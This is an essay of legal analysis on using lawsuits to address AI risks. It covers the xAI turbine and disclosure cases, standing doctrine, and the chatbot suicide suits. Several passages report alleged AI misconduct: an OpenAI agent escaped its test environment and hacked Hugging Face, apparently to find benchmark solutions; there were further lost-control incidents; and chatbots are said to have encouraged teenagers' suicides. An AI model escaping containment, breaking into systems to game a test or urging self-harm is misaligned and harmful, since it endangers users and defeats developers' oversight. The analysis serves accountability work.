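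The NAACP has asked for a preliminary injunction, and The Vanguard USA's account of the October ruling listed that request as undecided. Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, reported that on 30 November the government asked the court for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss the case. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), expects an appeal to have substantial consequences for other citizen suits. If the government could dismiss any citizen suit it disliked, the right to sue would be least useful when officials sided with the company.

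xAI has a permit for a permanent plant with 41 turbines and says it will remove all 69 temporary ones by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). Removing them could make part of the case moot before the court rules on the merits, although the NAACP also seeks civil penalties for the period when the turbines ran.

The lawsuit over xAI's turbines applies EDF's method to a frontier AI developer. The plaintiffs have a pollutant they can measure and a permit rule that the company has allegedly broken, and xAI can replace the turbines without giving up its data centre. But the suit addresses air pollution. An injunction could slow a training run by cutting its electricity, but xAI could restore the supply by obtaining a permit, without changing how it tests or contains Grok.

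### Defending a disclosure law

Outsiders can also help defend a statute they cannot enforce. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the law, citing the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), an analysis by the privacy association IAPP.

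In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction. He held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not declare the law constitutional (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

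The central dispute in the appeal is how closely the judges should examine the law. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026), filed in support of the state, compares the required summaries to ingredient labels and treats them as commercial speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, a government can usually make companies disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products if the requirement isn't unjustified or too burdensome. The brief adds that developers don't have to hand over datasets or source code. According to a summary by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which joined the brief, it also argues that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business.

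The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The judges' questions at the hearing are only a rough guide to how they will rule.

LASST says the decision in xAI's appeal will directly affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A win for California would help those laws but might not ensure that they survive. A list of data sources is fairly easy to call factual, but SB 53 also makes large developers describe how they assess catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that such an assessment is a contested opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X, Elon Musk's social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they handled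 hate speech and disinformation. The court's reasoning in xAI's appeal may therefore matter more to safety campaigners than the result.

### What a NEPA for AI would need

Under a statute that copied NEPA, outsiders would need an agency decision to challenge. Congress could create one by requiring a company to get a licence before it trains a model above some computing threshold, or before it releases one.

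The study of effects would be harder to time for AI than for railways. In *Heckler*, Wright held that the duty to study effects arises when an agency commits itself to a course of action. If the licence covered only public release, the study would come after a model had finished training and perhaps after months of use inside the company. Several of the worst AI dangers, such as theft of the model's weights or the model's escape during testing, can arise before release. To cover these dangers, the statute would have to require a study before training and another when tests revealed unexpected abilities.

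The study would need defined contents. By analogy with NEPA, the developer or agency would have to describe the main ways the model could cause a catastrophe, what remains unknown about them, and alternatives such as a smaller training run, tighter containment or no release. It would have to publish most of this, withholding details that would help an attacker. The public would need time to comment. George MacKinnon, one of the *Heckler* judges, complained that the foundation had raised no objection while NIH was considering the experiment, which left the courts with a poorer record.

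Finally, outsiders would need a right to sue and an effective remedy. *Seven County* suggests that courts would otherwise defer heavily to the agency and might let training continue while the agency corrected a flawed study. Congress could write a stricter rule, such as making the licence invalid until the agency completed an adequate assessment. Plaintiffs in federal court would still have to establish constitutional standing.

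The main objection to such a statute is that people would use it to obstruct. MacKinnon agreed with the result in *Heckler* but warned that it would be "a national catastrophe" if environmental litigation crippled genetic engineering through delay. Some critics think NEPA has crippled building in this way. A 2025 post on The Volokh Conspiracy blames expansive court decisions for trapping worthwhile projects in years of litigation. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that lower courts turned a procedural duty into a means of blocking infrastructure. The Supreme Court made much the same complaint in *Seven County*, describing NEPA as a "legislative acorn" that had become a "judicial oak" (quoted in Orrick's *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction*, 2025).

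The objection is stronger for AI in one respect, because developers release new models every few months and a two-year review would often concern a system that nobody used any more. Agencies afraid of being sued would also have a reason to write thousands of defensive pages that would not make anyone safer. Supporters of a statute can reply that a short delay is a minor harm compared with an irreversible disaster, and that *Heckler* shows judges can stop one poorly studied experiment without halting a whole field.

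A more basic weakness is that NEPA only requires officials to study the effects of a decision before making it. An agency could publish a frank account of a model's dangers and license it anyway. The Clean Air Act avoids this problem because it sets rules that companies can break, and Judge Brown could decide whether xAI's turbines were mobile without weighing the benefits of Grok. A citizen suit for AI could work the same way if a statute required specific precautions, such as an independent test before release or a security standard for model weights. Legislators could require a study straight away, but to require precautions they would have to choose them while experts still disagree about which ones work.

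## Whether a risk counts as an injury in federal court

Congress could write an AI statute that lets anyone sue, but federal courts would still dismiss some of the suits. Article III of the Constitution limits federal judges to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court reads to require that every plaintiff have standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue. Two members of a conservation group had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where they said American-funded projects threatened rare animals, and they hoped to go back some day. The Court held that this was not enough for standing, because neither had definite plans to return.

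A plaintiff must show injury in fact, causation (a fair connection between the harm and what the defendant did), and redressability. She must show all three separately for each remedy she seeks. Someone whom a company hurt last year can ask for money, but to get an injunction she must show that a future injury is likely. This is awkward for people worried about AI catastrophes, who usually want an injunction.

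### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2025, representing himself. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to regulate AI, but the bills had died early. He asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company put adequate safety measures in place. He called this a pause rather than a ban. It would end once OpenAI took steps it had said were needed, such as devoting 20 percent of its resources to safety research.

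Hunt made five claims under state law: public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn, negligent design, and violation of Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which requires the state to protect natural resources. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss them all. It argued that nuisance law did not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product and that Hunt was really raising policy questions, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

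Judge Jill Otake granted the motion on 17 September 2025, in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). She found no injury that had happened or was about to happen. Hunt had alleged that professional jobs "could" face disruption, that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and that tourism faced "potential" disruption. Otake italicized the quoted words and concluded that each harm depended on a long chain of possibilities. She also found the harms too general to be concrete, and no different for Hunt than for anyone else in Hawaii.

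Hunt argued that his knowledge of AI safety and his years of advocacy set him apart. He cited decisions of the Hawaii Supreme Court, but Otake replied that a plaintiff in federal court has to meet the stricter federal standard. She relied on *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from federal courts in Hawaii and California. Johnson had challenged what he said was an American policy of launching nuclear missiles on a computerized warning, and the court held that his "computer expertise" gave him no special right to sue.

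On redressability, OpenAI pointed out that rivals could go on offering comparable systems in Hawaii. Hunt answered that OpenAI dominated the market, and cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, even though such rules would slow global warming only slightly. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had authorized that kind of challenge. A plaintiff using a procedural right granted by Congress doesn't have to meet the normal standards for redressability and immediacy, but Hunt had no such right. Massachusetts's injury was also more personal than Hunt's, because the state owned coastline that the rising sea was already covering.

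Otake's reasoning on redressability is persuasive for harms such as job losses, but weak for the danger of an AI system escaping its developer's control. If OpenAI left Hawaii, employers could replace office workers with Google's models instead, so an order against OpenAI would save few jobs. But each developer adds to the danger of an escape. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing such a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9%, and stopping one developer lowers it to about 3.9%, unless the other four respond by taking more risks. However, Hunt's remedy was badly suited to this danger, because a model running in a data centre in Texas could escape whether or not people in Honolulu were allowed to use it.

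Otake let Hunt rewrite his complaint, except for the public trust claim, which she rejected because that doctrine binds the state, not private companies. She did not consider whether OpenAI's products were safe or rule on its alternative argument that the whole dispute was a political question for Congress and the president.

Hunt filed an amended complaint and again asked for an order against OpenAI. On 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI replied that Hunt's fears about the future were not injuries and that shutting it out of Hawaii would not redress them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). News coverage doesn't report a ruling on the new complaint.

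The September order is a trial court's decision, so it binds no other judge, and Hunt had no lawyer. It is also a poor test of whether catastrophic risk counts as an injury, because Hunt mentioned warnings of extinction but the harms he tied to Hawaii were mostly economic and cultural. A complaint about one specific danger, with evidence that it was likely and imminent, would have given the judge a harder question.

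### What Cousart decided

Otake also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a privacy suit by software engineers. Otake described it as the dismissal of a complaint about AI's risks to humanity, which wrongly suggests that it was an earlier version of Hunt's case. The judge dismissed *Cousart* because the complaint contained "swaths of unnecessary and distracting allegations" (Hughes, 2024, *OpenAI gets dismissal of privacy lawsuit filed by software engineers*).

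Judge Vince Chhabria criticized the plaintiffs for spending more than three pages on copyright without making a copyright claim. He accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but told them they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting", according to a Reuters report republished by ciplawyer.cn (2024). He let them file a shorter complaint. His remark is a warning about how to write a complaint, but he did not rule on whether a risk of catastrophe can be an injury.

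### The case for treating risk as an injury

People treat risk as a cost when they buy insurance and smoke alarms or demand higher wages for dangerous work. US regulators do the same when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and they commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that value, a 1 in 200,000 chance of death costs the person exposed more than $50. Someone whom a company cheated out of $50 plainly has an injury, so it seems odd to say that someone exposed to this risk has no injury.

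In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), the D.C. Circuit let plaintiffs challenge a forest plan that they said raised the danger of wildfire. It reasoned that the worse an injury would be, the smaller the increase in its probability has to be to establish standing. The Supreme Court quoted this approvingly in a footnote to *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Taken literally, this reasoning would help plaintiffs who fear an AI catastrophe more than almost anyone else, since no injury is more drastic. Courts also have a practical reason to act early, because nobody could usefully sue after a large enough disaster.

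It also should not matter that a catastrophe would hurt everyone. Otake faulted Hunt because he was in the same position as other Hawaii residents, but the Supreme Court distinguishes a shared opinion from a shared injury. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), it observed that each victim of a mass tort suffers personally, however many victims there are. If an AI-designed virus threatened the whole population, each person's own life would be at stake. It would be harder for a plaintiff to show that the threat is likely enough to count as an injury.

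The best precedent for plaintiffs on this point is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2006. EPA had allowed companies to keep producing some methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet light. By the industry's own estimate, the rule gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of a nonfatal skin cancer. The three judges first ruled that the group lacked standing, but on rehearing they decided that it had standing.

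They did so by counting the group's members. NRDC had nearly 500,000, and multiplying that by 1 in 200,000 gives 2.5 expected cancers. The judges, who had slightly different estimates from the two sides, inferred that two to four members would get cancer because of the rule. If the cases are independent of one another, the probability that at least one member gets cancer is:

1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^500,000 ≈ 92%

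Although the risk to each individual is small, the rule is therefore almost certain to hurt somebody in the group. In an organization with only 100 members facing the same risk, the chance that any of them would fall ill is just 0.05%. NRDC then lost on other grounds, and the judges said they were not deciding whether this quantitative approach was correct.

The arithmetic does not carry over to a global catastrophe. Suppose an AI disaster had a 1 in 200,000 chance of happening and would kill everyone if it did. Each NRDC member would face the same individual probability as before, and the expected number of victims among the members would still be 2.5. But because they would all die together, the chance that the disaster hurts at least one member would be only 1 in 200,000, or 0.0005%, no matter how many members NRDC had. The plaintiff has to argue either that the disaster itself is fairly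 likely or that merely living with the risk is the injury.

### What the Supreme Court requires

The Supreme Court has mostly treated risk as a prediction of injury rather than as an injury itself. *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) concerned a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued because they feared the government would intercept their conversations with people it was likely to target. By five votes to four, the Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs could be hurt only if officials targeted their contacts, used this law to do it, got a special court's approval, succeeded in the interception and caught the plaintiffs' own messages. The plaintiffs had spent money to avoid interception, for example by flying abroad to meet people, but the Court said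 they could not create standing by paying to avoid a speculative harm.

In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, and in 2014 it described the two standards as alternatives. It has never said what probability counts as substantial.

The D.C. Circuit had already narrowed its approach in *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a challenge to a rule on tyre-pressure warning systems. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that a stricter rule would prevent more crashes. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the court, worried that this reasoning would let almost anyone challenge almost any safety regulation, since a stricter rule could nearly always save a few more people. He required a plaintiff to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after accounting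 for that increase. The group filed statistical evidence, which the court found insufficient in 2008.

Kavanaugh's test is hard to meet for plaintiffs who fear a rare disaster. A new model might double the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The increase looks substantial, but the resulting probability probably does not. Under *Mountain States*, a judge could accept the low probability because the harm would be so severe, but *Public Citizen* seems to require a minimum probability however bad the outcome.

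In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected much of what remained of the membership argument. It refused to infer from an environmental group's size that some member would probably visit a forest affected by the challenged rules, and required the group to name a member who would. The Court allowed an exception where the challenged conduct affects every member, which would fit a global catastrophe, but the group would still need to show a harm likely enough to count as an injury.

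In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court held that a risk of future harm does not by itself entitle people to damages. A credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists and drug traffickers. Those whose reports had gone to businesses could collect damages, but the other 6,332 could not, because the risk that the bureau would send out their reports had never materialized. The Court accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can support an injunction, so an injunction is the only remedy that exposure to AI risk could plausibly support on its own.

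Kavanaugh, by then on the Supreme Court, wrote for all nine justices in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors who opposed abortion had challenged looser rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. They didn't prescribe it, but said they might have to treat patients with complications. The Court found the link between the rules and any injury to the doctors too speculative, and refused to open federal courts to "concerned bystanders". It also rejected the argument that medical groups had standing because they had spent money studying and opposing the rules.

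That last holding directly affects AI safety groups. LASST sued OpenAI in late September 2026 over the hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST claims it was harmed because it diverted resources to educate regulators and the public about the incident. That claim would probably fail in federal court, but LASST filed in state court.

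Federal judges have since applied these rules to less dramatic dangers from AI. A New York judge refused to consider an injunction for news outlets that said ChatGPT might reproduce their articles, because they had not shown a "substantial risk" that it would, according to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024). In *Thele v. Google*, decided in July 2026, users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant in their email and that it could have collected medical and financial details. The law blog Inside Class Actions concludes from the judge's reasoning that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool did, not only what it could do.

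A developer's test results could satisfy that principle better than general warnings could. If tests found that a model regularly broke out of its containment, and the developer kept running it under the same conditions, a judge might see a substantial risk of another escape. The chain of events would also be shorter than in *Clapper*. An escape depends mainly on the developer's own system and precautions, whereas for a model to help someone make a biological weapon, an unknown criminal has to want one, obtain the materials and succeed. The plaintiff would still have to show that an escape was likely to hurt her, because a model could escape without causing a catastrophe.

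### A collider and a reactor

In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in the same Hawaii court that later heard Hunt's case. They feared it might create tiny black holes or other exotic matter that would destroy the Earth. The accelerator belonged to CERN, the European physics laboratory, but the US government had contributed $531 million. They named the Department of Energy and others as defendants and argued that NEPA required an environmental review.

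The trial judge dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September, finding that the American contribution, less than a tenth of the cost, did not make the collider a major federal action. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 for lack of standing. Wagner had alleged at most that the experiments might have bad consequences, and the judges held that speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. Even if such fear were an injury, the United States did not control CERN, so an American impact statement would not have prevented the destruction of the Earth that he feared.

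The judges gave no weight to the size of the feared disaster. Physicists had studied the collisions and found no danger, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar ones throughout the Earth's history. Experts are much more divided about AI, and some of the people building it have signed warnings about extinction. Sancho's case would therefore be a weaker precedent against a plaintiff with good evidence than against one who relied only on the size of the possible harm. But it does not support the idea that a court will count a tiny probability of disaster as an injury because the disaster would be total.

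*Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) reached the opposite result. The Price-Anderson Act capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. An environmental group, a labour union and people who lived near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas argued that the cap was unconstitutional because it could leave victims of a meltdown uncompensated. No meltdown had happened, and nobody could show that one was likely.

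The Supreme Court found an injury in the plants' ordinary operation, which would release small amounts of radiation and warm the lakes where people fished and swam. The trial judge had found that the utility probably would not have finished the plants without the liability cap. The cap therefore helped cause the warming, and striking down the cap would probably prevent it. The Court didn't have to decide whether fear of a meltdown also counted as an injury.

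The plaintiffs also did not have to show that their injury was related to their legal argument, so they could use warm lakes to establish standing and then argue about catastrophe. Several justices thought this reasoning was strained, and John Paul Stevens objected that the chain of contingencies was too fragile. The plaintiffs still lost, because the Court upheld the cap.

The closest AI equivalent to *Duke Power* would arise if Congress capped developers' liability for disasters. People living beside a data centre might then challenge the cap, citing the noise, heat or turbine exhaust as their injury. They would have to show that the company would not run the data centre without the cap. That is harder to show than it was for nuclear plants in the 1970s, because companies have been building data centres without a cap. They would also have to argue that the cap was unlawful, and *Duke Power*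 is a strong precedent against them.

### Could a hacked company sue?

A company that AI agents have broken into has a better claim to standing than the people by the lake, and its injury comes from the same failure of containment that worries safety advocates. Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that an agent running on OpenAI's models took between 9 and 13 July 2026. The agent spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and it exploited flaws that exposed credentials and let it run its own code. Investigating and repairing such an intrusion costs money, so a federal court would easily find a past injury.

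The company could bring a federal claim, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of unauthorized access sue for compensation and an injunction if their losses are large enough. OpenAI would probably answer that it never intended the access, but that dispute is about liability and would not stop the court from hearing the case.

An injunction is harder to get. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a motorist unconscious during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court let him seek damages but not an order against the chokehold, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face would likewise have to show a real threat of another attack on its systems.

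California's complaint, filed in November 2026, contains allegations that would help a plaintiff. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and it names the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation in connection with some of them. It also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped and reached an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the training run continued for two more hours. These allegations are unproven, and the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks. They would be evidence that escapes recur, but not that the next one would affect the same victim.

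Hugging Face can explain why an agent might target it again. Its investigators believe the agent broke in because it inferred that the platform might hold solutions to the test it was taking. Another agent trying to cheat on a test could break in for the same reason. This makes a site that hosts AI benchmarks a more predictable target than a hospital or a bank, though OpenAI could reply that its new safeguards make another break-in unlikely.

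Redressability would be easier to show than it was for Hunt. After California sued, an OpenAI spokesman said the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, as Khaleej Times reported in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). That defence would not matter much in this kind of case, because an order keeping OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face would remove one source of attacks even if Google's agents remained a threat.

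It is less certain how much the order could change at OpenAI, because judges generally limit an injunction to what the plaintiff needs. In April 2026 a California state judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That order protected the woman who had sued but did not require OpenAI to change how ChatGPT treats other potential stalkers. A judge in a hacking case might similarly order OpenAI to block its agents from one company's addresses.

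Hugging Face could argue that such a block would not work. The agent left OpenAI's test environment, set itself up on an outside system and attacked from there, so the next attack might never pass through a filter inside the test environment. To protect this one plaintiff, OpenAI would have to prevent its agents from escaping. The judge could then order better isolation, live monitoring and an automatic stop when an agent breaks out, which would benefit everyone else too. This is the most promising way in federal court to use an ordinary injury to challenge a practice that creates catastrophic risk.

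The order would still cover only the practice that threatened the plaintiff. The Supreme Court held in *DaimlerChrysler v. Cuno* (2006) that standing to bring one claim does not give a plaintiff standing to bring others. A company whose servers OpenAI's agents had attacked could challenge how OpenAI contains the agents during hacking tests, but it could not use that injury to challenge how OpenAI screens its models for help with biological weapons or protects their weights from theft.

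This route also needs a victim who is willing to sue. Hugging Face has agreed to be bought by Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, and it indicated that it would not sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he then decided it was important that "somebody do it".

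## Chatbot deaths as product-liability cases

A parent whose child has died can easily show an injury, even in federal court. Since October 2024, bereaved families and some surviving users have sued Character.AI, OpenAI and Google, mostly claiming that the chatbot was a defective product. In one of these suits, a federal court issued a detailed ruling before the parties settled. Court records and press reports up to the start of December 2026 show no trial in any of the others.

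### What a family has to prove

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if it was careful. The defect can be a fault in one unit, a flaw in the design or a missing warning. Chatbot suits allege design flaws and missing warnings, because everyone who uses a given model gets the same design. Families usually add a negligence claim, which requires them to show that the company was careless.

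California courts judge designs by two tests, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in a foreseeable way. A family can argue that nobody expects a homework assistant to help a child plan his death. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited this test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that few jurors know how a language model should behave over thousands of messages.

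The risk-utility test asks whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost in money and lost usefulness. Economists would say that a company should add a safeguard when

B < P × L

where B is the full cost of the safeguard, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm. If a safeguard cost $30 million a year and would probably prevent five deaths, each valued at $10 million, leaving it out would be hard to defend. Lawyers rarely present the sum to a jury this way, but they argue about the same quantities.

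In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

A failure-to-warn claim is easier to explain to a jury. The company must warn of dangers it knew or could have known about, and the plaintiff must show that a warning would have changed what happened. A company can often meet this duty by adding a notice without changing the model, which is a drawback for anyone seeking safer AI.

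### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court in Orlando in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The app let users message invented characters, and he mostly chose ones based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that some of the conversations were sexual and that her son came to believe he was in love with one character. He quit his basketball team and withdrew from his family. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In his last messages, in February 2024, he asked the character what would happen if he came home to her right away, and the reply urged him to. He died by suicide moments later.

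In her 21 May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway took these allegations as true and let most of the case proceed. Character.AI had argued that it provided a service, so strict liability didn't apply. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, including in suits that blamed video games for killings. Conway distinguished the app from the words it conveyed. She relied partly on a Florida case in which the trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product after a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver.

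Garcia complained that Character.AI didn't check ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and programmed its characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects like these "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." This distinction works well for a missing age check but poorly for a character that insists it is a real person, because the alleged design flaw is then what the character writes.

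Conway ruled that the chatbot was a product for the claims about design. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death, and other judges can disagree with her. Reports sometimes understate or overstate her decision. For example, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, wrongly says that the ruling left open whether the chatbot was a product.

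Courts may well treat chatbots as products in California, where families have filed most of the suits against OpenAI. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that social media platforms were not products, but she allowed a negligence claim to proceed. Later that year, a federal judge in California decided that some features of those platforms were enough like physical goods to support product claims. OpenAI still disputes that its chatbot is a product, and made that argument to a federal court in Florida in October 2026 (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

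If OpenAI wins that argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to show that the company owed the user a duty of care. California's Supreme Court held in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to the pastors. The families could answer that ChatGPT encouraged the user, which is worse than failing to rescue him. Conway found a duty under Florida law because Character.AI, by releasing its app, had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. She did not treat the company as the boy's guardian.

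Conway's ruling on Google may matter most for frontier AI. Character.AI released the app, but its founders had worked on a similar model at Google, which later supplied the company with specialised computing. Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. Conway held that, if the allegations were true, this research could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. Frontier developers also study their models' dangers internally, and a plaintiff could use those studies in the same way. Unfortunately, this might lead a company to study those dangers less.

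Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury heard her evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases end.

### The First Amendment and Section 230

Character.AI's main defence was that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes the precedents behind this argument, in which courts dismissed claims blaming media companies for suicides and killings. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court held that parents could not sue over an Ozzy Osbourne song they blamed for their son's suicide.

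Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage." The company had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person who hands a decision to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice.

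Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that it was wrong. FIRE, a free-speech organization, called the judge's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and noted that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The critics have a good point. Text that conveys ideas to a reader looks like speech, however a company produces it, and the reader's right to receive it doesn't obviously depend on its having a human author.

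Even so, some suits could survive if courts treated chatbot output as speech. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had led teenagers to race each other on a highway, killing another driver. The First Amendment did not excuse the danger the station's words created. A family's case is strongest when it concerns features such as age checks and alerts to parents, and weakest when it asks a court to decide what a chatbot may say about death. Containment failures should be easier still for plaintiffs, because an AI agent that breaks into a server isn't conveying an idea to anyone.

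Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a separate defence, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Families can reply that nobody else wrote ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could argue that its models rework other people's text and respond to users' prompts, but the answers are new text, so the comparison with a website hosting posts is strained. Conway's ruling didn't address Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*.

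Social media companies have a better claim to this immunity, but it has not fully protected them. According to Mondaq, courts have let plaintiffs sue over a platform's own design while blocking claims about what users posted. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) describes two March 2026 verdicts against Meta in cases that used this strategy. One jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Those verdicts don't bind the judges in the ChatGPT cases, but they show that jurors will hold a technology company responsible for how its product is designed.

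### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help draft a suicide note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's website. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their claims, which include defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

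The complaint also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into about a week to launch before a Google product. Of the allegations in the case, this one is the most relevant to how developers manage catastrophic risk, since a developer that rushes one kind of test may rush others. If the case reaches full discovery, the Raines' lawyers could ask for the test schedules and the internal messages about them.

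OpenAI denied responsibility. In its answer, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT." It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had tried to get around its safeguards. Google responded similarly when a father sued over his son's death after conversations with its Gemini chatbot. It said Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline several times but conceded that AI models are "not perfect," as Axios reported.

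Misuse is a complete defence only if the company couldn't have foreseen it, and OpenAI's own statistics make it hard to argue that it couldn't. In 2025 the company reported that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.35 million of its 900 million users. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. A jury could conclude that a distressed teenager talking for months was a predictable user, and that OpenAI knew its protections would be weakest for him. The jury could still assign some of the fault to Adam and reduce the damages.

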